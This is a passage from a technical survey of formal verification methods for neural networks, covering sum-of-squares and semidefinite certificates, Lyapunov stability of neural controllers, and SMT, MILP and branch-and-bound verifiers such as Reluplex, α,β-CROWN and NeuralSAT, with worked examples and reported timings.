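The identity holds because, with s written as y₁ + y₂ in the first square, the two squares and 1 − x² add up to 2 − 2s + 2y₁² + 2y₂² − 2xy₁ + 2xy₂, and the last two terms of the identity cancel everything except 2 − 2s. For every input in [−1, 1], the squares and 1 − x² are nonnegative and the last two brackets are zero, so 2 − 2s ≥ 0 and therefore s ≤ 1. The proof covers all these inputs without separate cases for which ReLU is active.

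### Gram matrices and semidefinite programs

A polynomial p is a *sum of squares* (SOS) if p = r₁² + … + rₖ² for some polynomials r₁, …, rₖ. To find them, one collects the monomials of up to half the degree of p in a vector z and writes

p = zᵀQz

with a symmetric matrix Q, the *Gram matrix*. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, it factors as LᵀL, and p is the sum of the squares of the entries of Lz. Conversely, every sum of squares comes from such a matrix.

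For p = x⁴ − x² + 1, the vector is z = (1, x, x²). The monomial x² arises both as x · x and as 1 · x², so Q is not unique. If q is the entry for 1 and x², then the entry for x and x must be −1 − 2q. Setting q = 0 puts −1 on the diagonal, so Q is not positive semidefinite. It is positive semidefinite for every q from −1 to −1/2. At q = −1 this gives p = (1 − x²)² + x², and at q = −1/2 it gives p = (x² − 1/2)² + 3/4.

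When the matrices are large, a semidefinite program (SDP) carries out this search. Its unknowns are the entries of Q, and its linear constraints require the coefficients of zᵀQz to equal those of p. The feasible matrices form a convex set, so the solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the identity p = zᵀQz holds only approximately until Q is rounded to an exact solution.

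Deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard, while an SDP can search for squares in polynomial time, as Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, point out. The price is that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial,

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is nonnegative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². If M were a sum of squares, the degrees of its terms would allow only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy² inside the squares. The term x²y² could then come only from squaring xy, so its coefficient could not be −3. However, (x² + y² + 1)M is a sum of squares. Since x² + y² + 1 is always positive, this also proves that M is nonnegative, with a certificate of degree 8 instead of 6.

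### The Positivstellensatz and the hierarchy of degrees

Verification needs inequalities on a set rather than everywhere. Let S be the set of points where g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₚ ≥ 0 and h₁ = 0, …, h_q = 0. The *Positivstellensatz*, which Gilbert Stengle published in 1974, states that S is empty exactly if

−1 = σ₀ + Σσᵢgᵢ + Σσᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ + … + Σtⱼhⱼ

for some sums of squares σ and some polynomials t. The dots stand for products of three or more of the g's. One direction is easy, because at a point of S the right-hand side would be nonnegative and could not equal −1. The deep part is that every empty set of this kind has such a certificate. In Example A, dividing the identity for 2(1 − s) by 2ε and adding (s − 1 − ε)/ε gives −1, which proves that no input produces s ≥ 1 + ε.

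The theorem gives no bound on the degrees of the multipliers σ and t. Programs therefore fix a degree, solve the SDP, and try a higher degree if they find no certificate. Each higher degree still allows all the lower-degree certificates, so the results never get worse, but the matrices in the SDP grow.

Example A already needs more than the lowest level. Suppose that the input constraints are 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0, and that their multipliers are nonnegative constants a and b. A certificate for any bound s ≤ γ would then imply

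γ − s ≥ a(1 − x) + b(1 + x)

for every real x, including those outside [−1, 1], because the other terms are nonnegative wherever the network equations hold. At x = R and x = −R the output is s = R. Averaging the two inequalities gives γ − R ≥ a + b ≥ 0, which is false for R > γ. So this level proves no bound at all, although s ≤ 1 is true. The proof above succeeds because it uses the product (1 − x)(1 + x) = 1 − x². Multipliers of degree 2 would also do, since

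1 − x² = ½(1 + x)²(1 − x) + ½(1 − x)²(1 + x).

A solver can also look for the best bound instead of testing a given one. For an output y and a direction c, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, minimize γ subject to the condition that

γ − cᵀy − Σtⱼhⱼ − Σσᵢgᵢ

is a sum of squares. The result is a guaranteed bound cᵀy ≤ γ. Repeating this for several directions encloses the possible outputs in a polytope.

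### The size of the matrix

For a certificate of degree 4 in n variables, z contains all monomials of degree at most 2: the constant 1, the n variables, their n squares and the n(n − 1)/2 products of two different variables. That makes (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 monomials, and the Gram matrix has one row and one column for each.

| Variables n | Side at degree 2 | Side at degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 |
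| 100 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 |

Every hidden neuron adds a variable. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, would need a 46,971 × 46,971 matrix at degree 4. Matching coefficients is a bigger problem than storing this matrix, because the solver must match one for each monomial of degree up to 4, and 100 variables already give about 4.6 million monomials.

In a layered network, the Gram matrix can be split into smaller ones because the constraints on a neuron involve only its own layer and the one before. The variables form the nodes of a graph, and two nodes are joined if they occur in the same constraint. Joining all variables within each pair of neighbouring layers makes these pairs the largest groups of mutually joined variables, or *cliques*. It also makes the graph *chordal*, which means that every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes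 that are not neighbours on the cycle. For a chordal graph, a 1988 theorem of Agler, Helton, McCullough and Rodman splits the Gram matrix into a sum of small matrices, one for each clique and each without negative eigenvalues, provided that all entries linking non-neighbouring layers are set to zero.

If a network has 1,000 neurons in 100 layers of 10, each pair of adjacent layers has 20 variables and needs a matrix of side 231 at degree 4. About 100 of these matrices replace a single matrix of side 501,501. This method saves nothing if the same neurons form one wide layer. It can also weaken the bound, because it leaves out products of distant variables that a certificate might need.

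### Bounds on network outputs

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested the sparse method on small networks with random weights, two inputs and two outputs, using a four-core computer. Their comparison included DeepPoly (a fast bound-propagation method) and an early version of α,β-CROWN.

| Network | SOS, multipliers of degree 2 | SOS, constant multipliers | α,β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
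| 5 layers of 8 ReLUs | 688 s | 3.3 s | 4.7 s | 0.02 s |
| 5 layers of 25 sigmoids | too expensive | 71.0 s | 38.9 s | 0.05 s |
| 12 layers of 5 tanh neurons | 462 s | 2.0 s | 208 s | 0.2 s |

For the ReLU network, degree-2 multipliers gave nearly optimal bounds. Constant multipliers only matched the bounds from DeepSDP, an older semidefinite method, so improving on DeepSDP required the degree-2 multipliers, which took about 200 times as much computation. For the sigmoid network, even constant multipliers gave tighter bounds than α,β-CROWN.

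Exploiting sparsity helped most on deep networks. With 100 layers, the SOS method without sparsity exceeded its time limit after only two neurons per layer. With two ReLUs per layer, the sparse method's running time grew with depth about as slowly as α,β-CROWN's, but α,β-CROWN failed numerically beyond 400 layers.

The networks have random weights, so these results are hard to transfer to trained networks. In the earlier version of the paper, Newton and Papachristodoulou bounded a network of ten layers with 50 sigmoids each, but its outputs barely changed with the input, which makes a tight bound less impressive. The networks in the table also have only 40 to 125 neurons, so the timings are mainly of historical interest.

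Newer work uses semidefinite reasoning inside faster methods. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tightens bound propagation for inputs that lie in a Euclidean ball. The experiments include networks with 65,000 neurons and more than 2 million parameters, which are too large for traditional semidefinite methods. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a network with one neuron and a ball centred at zero, their bound can be up to √n times tighter, where n is the number of inputs.

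A small calculation shows where a gain of this size can come from. Let yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ), and let x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ r². The largest possible value of y₁ + … + yₙ is r√n. A method that treats the neurons separately knows only that each xᵢ lies between −r and r, and its best linear upper bound is yᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + r)/2. Adding these bounds gives r(n + √n)/2. With n = 100 and r = 1, this is 55, while the true maximum is 10. A certificate of degree 2 proves the exact value:

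(2r/√n)(r√n − Σyᵢ) = Σ(yᵢ − r/√n)² + (r² − Σxᵢ²) + Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² − 2Σ(yᵢ² − xᵢyᵢ).

It has the same form as the certificate for Example A. The gain depends on the shape of the input set. If each xᵢ can vary independently between −r and r, as in the usual robustness formula, the separate bounds already give the true maximum, rn.

*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) presents a semidefinite verifier aimed at large datasets with many classes. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies a numerical problem that arises when the set of admissible matrices has an empty interior, because standard SDP algorithms move through that interior. For example, if the constraints force a neuron's output to be zero, they also force a diagonal entry of a matrix in the SDP to be zero, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue and lies on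 the boundary.

### Searching for a Lyapunov function

In Example B, the closed loop is dx/dt = x³ − 2x and the candidate Lyapunov function is V = x². The certificate is

−dV/dt = 4x² − 2x⁴ = 2x² + 2x²(1 − x²).

On [−1, 1] the last term is nonnegative, so dV/dt ≤ −2x², which is negative except at 0. Since V = x², this bound equals −2V, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

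Here V was given, but the SDP could have found it. Let V = ax² with an unknown a > 0, and let cx² be the multiplier of 1 − x². Then

−dV/dt = (4a − c)x² + (c − 2a)x⁴ + cx²(1 − x²),

and the proof works whenever 2a ≤ c < 4a. The unknowns a and c occur only in linear expressions. The same holds in general, because differentiating V and adding multiples of known constraints are both linear operations. An SDP can therefore search for the Lyapunov function and the proof that it decreases at the same time.

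The search is no longer convex if something else is unknown as well. If the control law is u = −kx with an unknown k, the derivative of V contains the product ak. If the region is x² ≤ ρ with an unknown ρ, the certificate contains the product cρ. Programs then usually fix one factor, solve for the other, and alternate. In Example B one can see the result without a program, since

4x² − 2x⁴ = 2(2 − ρ)x² + 2x²(ρ − x²)

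proves stability on x² ≤ ρ for every ρ < 2. No method could go further, because the loop has other equilibria at ±√2.

### Neural controllers as constraints

Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, applies this search to a discrete-time loop x⁺ = f(x, u), where f is polynomial and a ReLU network computes u. Let λ stand for the outputs of all hidden neurons, and write the network's polynomial description as g(x, u, λ) ≥ 0 and h(x, u, λ) = 0. A second copy of the constraints, with x⁺, u⁺ and λ⁺, describes the network at the next step. The SDP looks for a polynomial V with

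V(x, u, λ) ≥ 0 and V(x⁺, u⁺, λ⁺) − V(x, u, λ) ≤ −‖x‖²

wherever all constraints hold. Adding up the second inequality along a run shows that the sum of all ‖x‖² is at most the starting value of V. An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero, so every run converges to the equilibrium. Because V may depend on the hidden neurons, it can be a different polynomial of x in each activation region.

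Korda's experiments used random linear plants and random ReLU networks, with a quadratic V and all polynomials in the certificate of degree at most 2. The solver times below are for networks with one hidden layer, measured on a laptop. A dash means that preparing the SDP took more than two hours.

| Plant states | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
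| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | – |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | – |
| 50 | 45.77 s | – | – | – |

Solving the SDP took 16.2 seconds for a plant with 10 states and a network of 30 layers with 20 neurons each. The reported times exclude preparation, which sometimes took longer than solving. The SDP gave a certificate for every stable loop in the experiments and for none of the unstable ones. However, the plants were easy cases. Korda scaled each plant matrix so that it shrank every vector, then hid this with a change of coordinates, which does not affect stability. Every plant was therefore stable even without its controller, and the network only had to keep it stable.

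Korda also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every linear plant and every ReLU controller with rational coefficients, whether the loop is globally asymptotically stable. The proof starts from an older theorem by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis on systems x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat cuts every coordinate off at −1 and 1. Stability is undecidable for these systems, and ReLUs can reproduce them because

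sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

Therefore, no formula can compute, from the plant and the weights, a degree at which a certificate must appear if the loop is stable. With such a formula, one could determine whether the loop is stable by solving the SDP at that degree. On a bounded set, however, Korda proves that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists under a smoothness condition related to exponential stability, meaning that runs approach the equilibrium at a guaranteed exponential rate.

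### Regions of attraction

Most real controllers work only near their operating point, so the useful result is an inner estimate of the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) computes this estimate for continuous-time loops in two steps. The first SOS program searches for a Lyapunov function V that decreases in a chosen region D. The second finds the largest γ for which the set V ≤ γ fits inside D. Runs that start in this set cannot leave it, so they converge.

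Their first example is a Duffing oscillator, a spring with an added cubic force, controlled by four ReLUs. They proved global stability with a V of degree 4. When they replaced the cubic term with linear bounds, they could prove stability only in a circle of radius 0.2. The discrete-time version was too large to solve. Like Korda's plants, this oscillator is stable without control.

The second plant has three states and is unstable on its own. A network with 25 tanh neurons stabilizes it. Using a quadratic V, Newton and Papachristodoulou obtained a region close to the true one, which they found by exhaustive search. The third example is an inverted pendulum, also with 25 tanh neurons. Its dynamics contain a sine, which is not a polynomial, so they used an enclosure of the sine for angles within 0.3 radians of upright. The resulting region was clearly larger than that of an earlier method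 that linearized the pendulum. A quadratic V also covered every pendulum length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, but only for angles within 0.1 radians.

The second step is essential, as a counterexample in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* demonstrates. The loop x⁺ = 2x is unstable, because the state doubles at every step. Take V = (x² − 4)²/5 on the region x² ≤ 1/4. V is never negative, and

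V(x) − V(2x) − x² = 3.8x² − 3x⁴,

which is nonnegative on the region. So V decreases by at least x² at each step while the run moves away from the equilibrium. V has a local maximum at 0, and no set of the form V ≤ γ around 0 fits inside the region.

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder offer two remedies. One restricts the search to functions that are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere in the region. The other searches for V together with a set that no run can leave. The second search involves products of unknowns, so their algorithm starts from a small set around the equilibrium and alternates between two SDPs, each of which keeps or enlarges the set.

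One test of the algorithm used a plant with two states and an input limited to magnitude 1, which no controller can stabilize globally. The network had 12 ReLUs, including two that limit the output, and imitated a *model predictive controller*, which solves an optimization problem at every step. After seven rounds with polynomials of degree 6, the certified region included some states for which the predictive controller's optimization problem has no solution.

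### Activation functions with exact polynomial descriptions

For tanh networks, part of the difficulty is the enclosure, since every neuron adds some slack. One can avoid it by training the controller with an activation function that has an exact polynomial description. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, propose

Rtanh(x) = 4x/(x² + 4),

which satisfies the single equation y(x² + 4) = 4x. In the pendulum controller, they replaced tanh by Rtanh and computed the region of attraction again with a V of degree 4. Its area grew from 0.94 to 58. This comparison is less clear than it looks, because the replacement also changes the controller. Rtanh is close to tanh only for small inputs. It reaches 1 at x = 2 and then falls back towards 0, so that Rtanh(10) is about 0.38. Some of the gain may therefore come from a different control law rather than from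 a tighter proof.

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder propose functions that keep the overall shape of the originals. To imitate softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, they use

y = x/2 + √(c + x²/4), with c > 0,

which is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = c. These are the constraints for ReLU with c in place of 0. Their substitute for tanh is y = kx/√(1 + k²x²), with k > 0. It rises steadily from −1 to 1, and the constraints xy ≥ 0 and y²(1 + k²x²) = k²x² describe it exactly. A network trained with these functions needs no enclosure. For an existing softplus or tanh network, they can only serve as the basis of one.

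The same paper extends the method to recurrent networks, which have an internal memory. The memory becomes part of the plant's state, and the equations that update it are added to the constraints. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder prove that this works for a broad class of recurrent networks, but neither of their examples has a controller with memory. The first example is a mass-spring-damper system whose controller consists of two softplus neurons. They prove its global stability with a V of degree 4.

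Rational functions also suggest a way to design the controller and prove stability in one SDP. For a plant dz/dt = f(z) + g(z)u, Newton and Papachristodoulou look for V, p and q such that

−∇V · (f + gu) − (p − qu)

is a sum of squares in z and u, and then use the control law u = p/q. They avoid products of unknowns by fixing the multiplier of the controller's equation at 1. They extend the idea to small rational networks and report controllers for plants with one and three states and for the pendulum.

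The condition has a flaw at the equilibrium, where ∇V is zero and the condition becomes q(0)u ≥ p(0) for every permitted u, positive or negative. If the controller gives u = 0 there, then p(0) = 0, so q(0) must also be 0, although the method requires q to be nonzero. The same argument applies to the rational networks if the hidden neurons take their correct values. A solver may still return a tiny nonzero q(0) within its numerical tolerance. In the pendulum example, the control signal jumps at a surface, and Newton and Papachristodoulou say that stability there needs further analysis. It would be safer to treat such a controller as a candidate, hold it fixed, and search for a new V.

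Apart from Korda, these papers give no solver times for their control loops.

| Loop | Source | States | Controller | Degree of V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear plant | Korda | 10 | 500 ReLUs | 2 | 59 s |
| Random linear plant | Korda | 50 | 10 ReLUs | 2 | 46 s |
| Duffing oscillator | Newton and Papachristodoulou | 2 | 4 ReLUs | 4 | not given |
| Unstable polynomial plant | Newton and Papachristodoulou | 3 | 25 tanh | 2 | not given |
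| Inverted pendulum | Newton and Papachristodoulou | 2 | 25 tanh | 4 | not given |
| Inverted pendulum | Newton and Papachristodoulou | 2 | 25 Rtanh | 4 | not given |
| Mass, spring and damper | Detailleur, Ducard and Onder | 2 | 2 of softplus type | 4 | not given |
| Plant with limited input | Detailleur, Ducard and Onder | 2 | 12 ReLUs | up to 6 | not given |

The large networks all come with linear plants and quadratic certificates. For nonlinear plants, the published examples stop at three states and 25 neurons.

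### When the search finds nothing

If an SDP has no solution, no certificate of the chosen form and degree exists, but the property may still be true. In Example A, constant multipliers could not prove any bound, while the next level proved the best one. For tanh networks, the SDP may also have no solution because the enclosure is too loose.

For stability there is a further reason, since a stable loop may have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a simple example in 2011:

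dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

Every run converges to the origin. A run that starts at a large point (k, k), however, first moves out to a distance that grows exponentially with k. V may not increase along the way, but a polynomial V is only polynomially large at the start. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² does prove stability, and its derivative is

dV/dt = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²)/(1 + x²).

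The numerator is a sum of squares, so the algebraic argument works once someone supplies the logarithm, but an SDP that searches only over polynomials cannot find that logarithm.

Solvers can also fail for purely numerical reasons. In the last round of the algorithm by Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, the solver returned "infeasible" for an SDP, although the previous step's solution was guaranteed to satisfy it. They attribute this error to the solver's numerical tolerances.

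## SMT, MILP and branch-and-bound on ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, a search through cases can always determine whether a property holds, even when a semidefinite program yields no certificate. Each case specifies which ReLUs are *active*, meaning their input is positive, and which are *inactive*. The network is linear within each case, so a linear program can check whether any input in that case violates the property.

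Each of the two ReLUs in Example A is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. If only the first is active, then s = x, and s > 1 contradicts x ≤ 1. If only the second is active, then s = −x, and s > 1 contradicts x ≥ −1. If neither is active, then x = 0 and s = 0, which contradicts s > 1. The two cannot both be active, because x and −x cannot both be positive. None of the four linear problems has a solution, so s ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1].

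The same argument for a network with n ReLUs could require solving 2ⁿ linear problems. SMT solvers, MILP solvers and branch-and-bound all search through these problems and differ mainly in how they rule out many at once.

### DPLL(T)

Most SMT solvers use a scheme called DPLL(T), which combines two programs. A SAT solver treats statements such as "neuron 1 is active" as true-or-false variables, ignoring their arithmetic meaning. A *theory solver* checks whether any real numbers satisfy the arithmetic behind these statements. (DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who invented the underlying search, and T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic.) The two programs repeat the following steps.

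1. The SAT solver picks an undecided statement and guesses that it is true or false.
2. It draws the consequences. The formula is a list of *clauses*, which are statements joined by "or". If all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the last must be true.
3. The theory solver checks the arithmetic constraints that the current choices imply.
4. If they contradict each other, the solver works out which choices are to blame, adds a clause that forbids this combination, and returns to an earlier choice.

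The answer is SAT if every statement has been assigned true or false and the theory solver finds numbers consistent with those assignments. It is UNSAT if a contradiction remains when there is no guess left to undo.

In Example A, suppose the solver first guesses that neuron 1 is active. Then x > 0 and y₁ = x. The input of neuron 2 is −x, which is negative, so y₂ = 0 without a further guess. This gives s = x ≤ 1, which contradicts s > 1. The solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive", which implies x ≤ 0, y₁ = 0, y₂ = −x and s ≤ 1. This again contradicts s > 1, and there is no guess to undo, so the solver returns UNSAT, having covered all four combinations with one guess.

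Larger networks need far more guesses about which ReLUs are active. When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017, existing tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex postpones the guesses. It extends the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The algorithm repeatedly moves such a variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable has room to compensate, the constraints have no solution.

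Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, represents each ReLU by an input variable and an output variable, whose values may at first violate the ReLU relation. When all bounds hold, it finds a ReLU whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two variables to make them match. This may push other variables out of bounds, which further simplex steps correct. The solver splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only if that ReLU repeatedly needs correction.

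In Example A, the values x = 0, y₁ = 1.5, y₂ = 0 and s = 1.5 satisfy all the linear constraints, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1.5. Setting y₁ to 0 makes s too small, and raising x to 1.5 takes it outside [−1, 1]. Other repairs also fail, so the solver eventually splits the first ReLU, and both cases end in a contradiction, as above.

In many practical problems, Reluplex finds a solution or a contradiction while most ReLUs are still unsplit. This let Katz and colleagues verify properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any network verified before. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds bounds on the neurons' possible values. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, still uses the Reluplex procedure.

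The late splits have a drawback. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Reluplex moves the choice of whether each ReLU is active or inactive from the SAT solver to the theory solver. As a result, it loses much of the benefit of learned clauses, which are a main reason SAT solvers can handle large problems.

### What makes the problem hard

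Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is in NP because, given the right combination of active and inactive ReLUs, solving one linear program produces a counterexample. It is NP-hard because a network can encode an arbitrary logical formula.

A benchmark by Edoardo Manino in the 2026 contest is built on such an encoding. Each input xᵢ stands for a true-or-false variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" can become the neuron

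ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 must not count as solutions. To exclude them, the second output adds up the terms

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

Such a term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula is therefore satisfiable if and only if some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. For v variables and c clauses, the construction uses a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

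In this construction, the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* contains a proof that, for one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification takes only polynomial time in the number of neurons. Each neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane in the input space, and N hyperplanes divide an n-dimensional space into at most

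C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. The method solves at least one linear program per region. With 100 neurons and two inputs there are at most 5,051 regions, although 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations. With 300 neurons and five inputs the limit is already about 20 billion.

The paper extends the result to *two-level lattice* networks, which compute minima and maxima of linear functions. Any ReLU network can be written in this form, but the conversion may make a deep network exponentially larger, so it is not a general solution.

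### The MILP encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming represents the choice between active and inactive by a number. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u is known, with l < 0 < u. A variable a, which may only be 0 or 1, enters four linear constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. A ReLU with l ≥ 0 is always active and one with u ≤ 0 is always inactive, so neither needs a 0/1 variable.

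MILP solvers first allow a to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from this *relaxation* leaves y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. If the relaxation proves the property, the solver stops. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, solves one problem with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and continues in the same way.

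In Example A, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1. The constraints on the first are y₁ ≤ a₁ and y₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁, and adding them gives 2y₁ ≤ x + 1. Similarly, the second gives 2y₂ ≤ 1 − x. Adding the two results gives 2s ≤ 2, so s ≤ 1. The variables a₁ and a₂ cancel, so the relaxation proves the claim without any search.

This depends on tight bounds l and u. If each ReLU's input were known only to lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the same steps would give s ≤ 1,000. MILP-based verifiers therefore use much of their computation to tighten bounds before the search begins.

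The relaxation can fail even with the best l and u. The network controller of Example B computes u = −2y₁ + 2y₂ with the same two ReLUs, so its exact output is −2x. At x = 0, the relaxation allows y₁ = 1/2 and y₂ = 0, which gives u = −1 instead of 0. Splitting the first ReLU removes the error. If the first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0, the second is inactive, and u = −2x. If the first is inactive, then x ≤ 0, the second outputs −x, and again u = −2x.

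Li and colleagues note that MILP suits relatively shallow networks with ReLU-type activations and that it makes little use of graphics processors.

### Bounds from layer to layer

The simplest way to bound a network is to compute an interval for each neuron in turn. In Example A, x lies in [−1, 1], so y₁ and y₂ both lie in [0, 1] and s lies in [0, 2]. The bound s ≤ 2 is correct but too weak, because it allows y₁ and y₂ to both be 1, although y₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and y₂ = 1 requires x = −1.

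Splitting the input at x = 0 fixes this. On [0, 1], the second ReLU's input is between −1 and 0, so y₂ = 0 and s ≤ 1. On [−1, 0], the first ReLU is inactive and again s ≤ 1.

*Linear bound propagation* avoids the split by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of numbers. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, it uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the top edge of the MILP triangle. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It then inserts the formula for the layer before and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to read off, since each input takes whichever end of its range gives the larger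 value.

For Example A the result is

s = y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because the calculation keeps track of how both neurons depend on it, which intervals cannot do.

The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. Slopes α₁ and α₂ give s ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. If α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the best bound this gives on [−1, 1] is s ≥ −1. Equal slopes give s ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent, similar to how networks are trained, and every intermediate choice gives a valid bound. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as one gradient computation.

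### Branch-and-bound on graphics processors

When the bounds are too weak to prove the property, α,β-CROWN splits the problem. It keeps a list of unsettled subproblems, takes a large batch from it and bounds the whole batch at once. It discards the subproblems whose bounds prove the property, splits each of the others in two, and returns the halves to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at the same time.

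Li and colleagues first run two steps that need less computation than branch-and-bound. One searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards a violation, and the other tries bound propagation without splits. They use branch-and-bound only on properties that neither step settles.

The verifier can split the range of an input or split a ReLU into its two cases. When splitting inputs, Li and colleagues usually choose the one whose coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the width of its range, is largest, because it contributes most to the looseness of the bound. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image.

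Input splitting may also never finish if the claim has no slack. An example is the claim that the controller of Example B satisfies u ≥ −2x, this time on [−1, 2]. Repeated halving never puts a boundary at 0, so one piece always contains 0 in its interior. On that piece the relaxation still allows a small positive y₁ at x = 0, and the proof fails by an ever smaller amount. A single ReLU split settles the claim. ReLU splitting always terminates if the verifier solves each fully split case exactly, because a network has only finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

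A ReLU split adds a condition such as z ≤ 0, which is not a range for any input. α,β-CROWN includes it by means of a multiplier β. Suppose that the condition is x ≤ 0 and the verifier needs an upper bound on x. The input box [−1, 1] alone gives x ≤ 1. But −x is nonnegative in this case, so for every β ≥ 0

x ≤ x + β(−x) = (1 − β)x,

and β = 1 gives x ≤ 0. The program optimizes the β's together with the slopes.

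α,β-CROWN has kept borrowing from its competitors. It adds *cutting planes*, extra linear inequalities of a kind that MILP solvers use, and it hands smaller networks to a MILP solver together with tight values for l and u. A further addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes the parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already settled. Its developers told Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it cut the running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions.

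### NeuralSAT

Plain branch-and-bound does not reuse what it derives in one branch to prune others. If neurons 3 and 7 cannot both be active, it may derive this again in thousands of branches, whereas a DPLL(T) solver records the conflict once as a clause that applies throughout the search.

NeuralSAT, the verifier of Duong and colleagues, combines such clauses with fast bounds. It uses one true-or-false variable per ReLU, and its theory solver consists of linear bound propagation and linear programming. Their worked example is the network

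x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1,

with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2]. The claim is x₅ ≤ 0.

1. The first bound is x₅ ≤ 1, which is not enough. NeuralSAT guesses that x₄ is inactive.
2. The bound becomes x₅ ≤ −1, so no violation is possible in this case. The solver learns that x₄ must be active.
3. With x₄ active, the bound is x₅ ≤ 0.5. The input of x₃ is now at least 0.5, so x₃ must be active too, and the solver need not guess.
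4. With both active, x₅ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. There is no guess left to undo, and the claim is proved.

On harder problems, NeuralSAT also restarts, dropping all its guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and can then guess in a better order. On one difficult benchmark, clause learning and restarts together raised the number of solved problems by 53 percent. NeuralSAT clearly outperformed Marabou, which uses bounds but learns no clauses.

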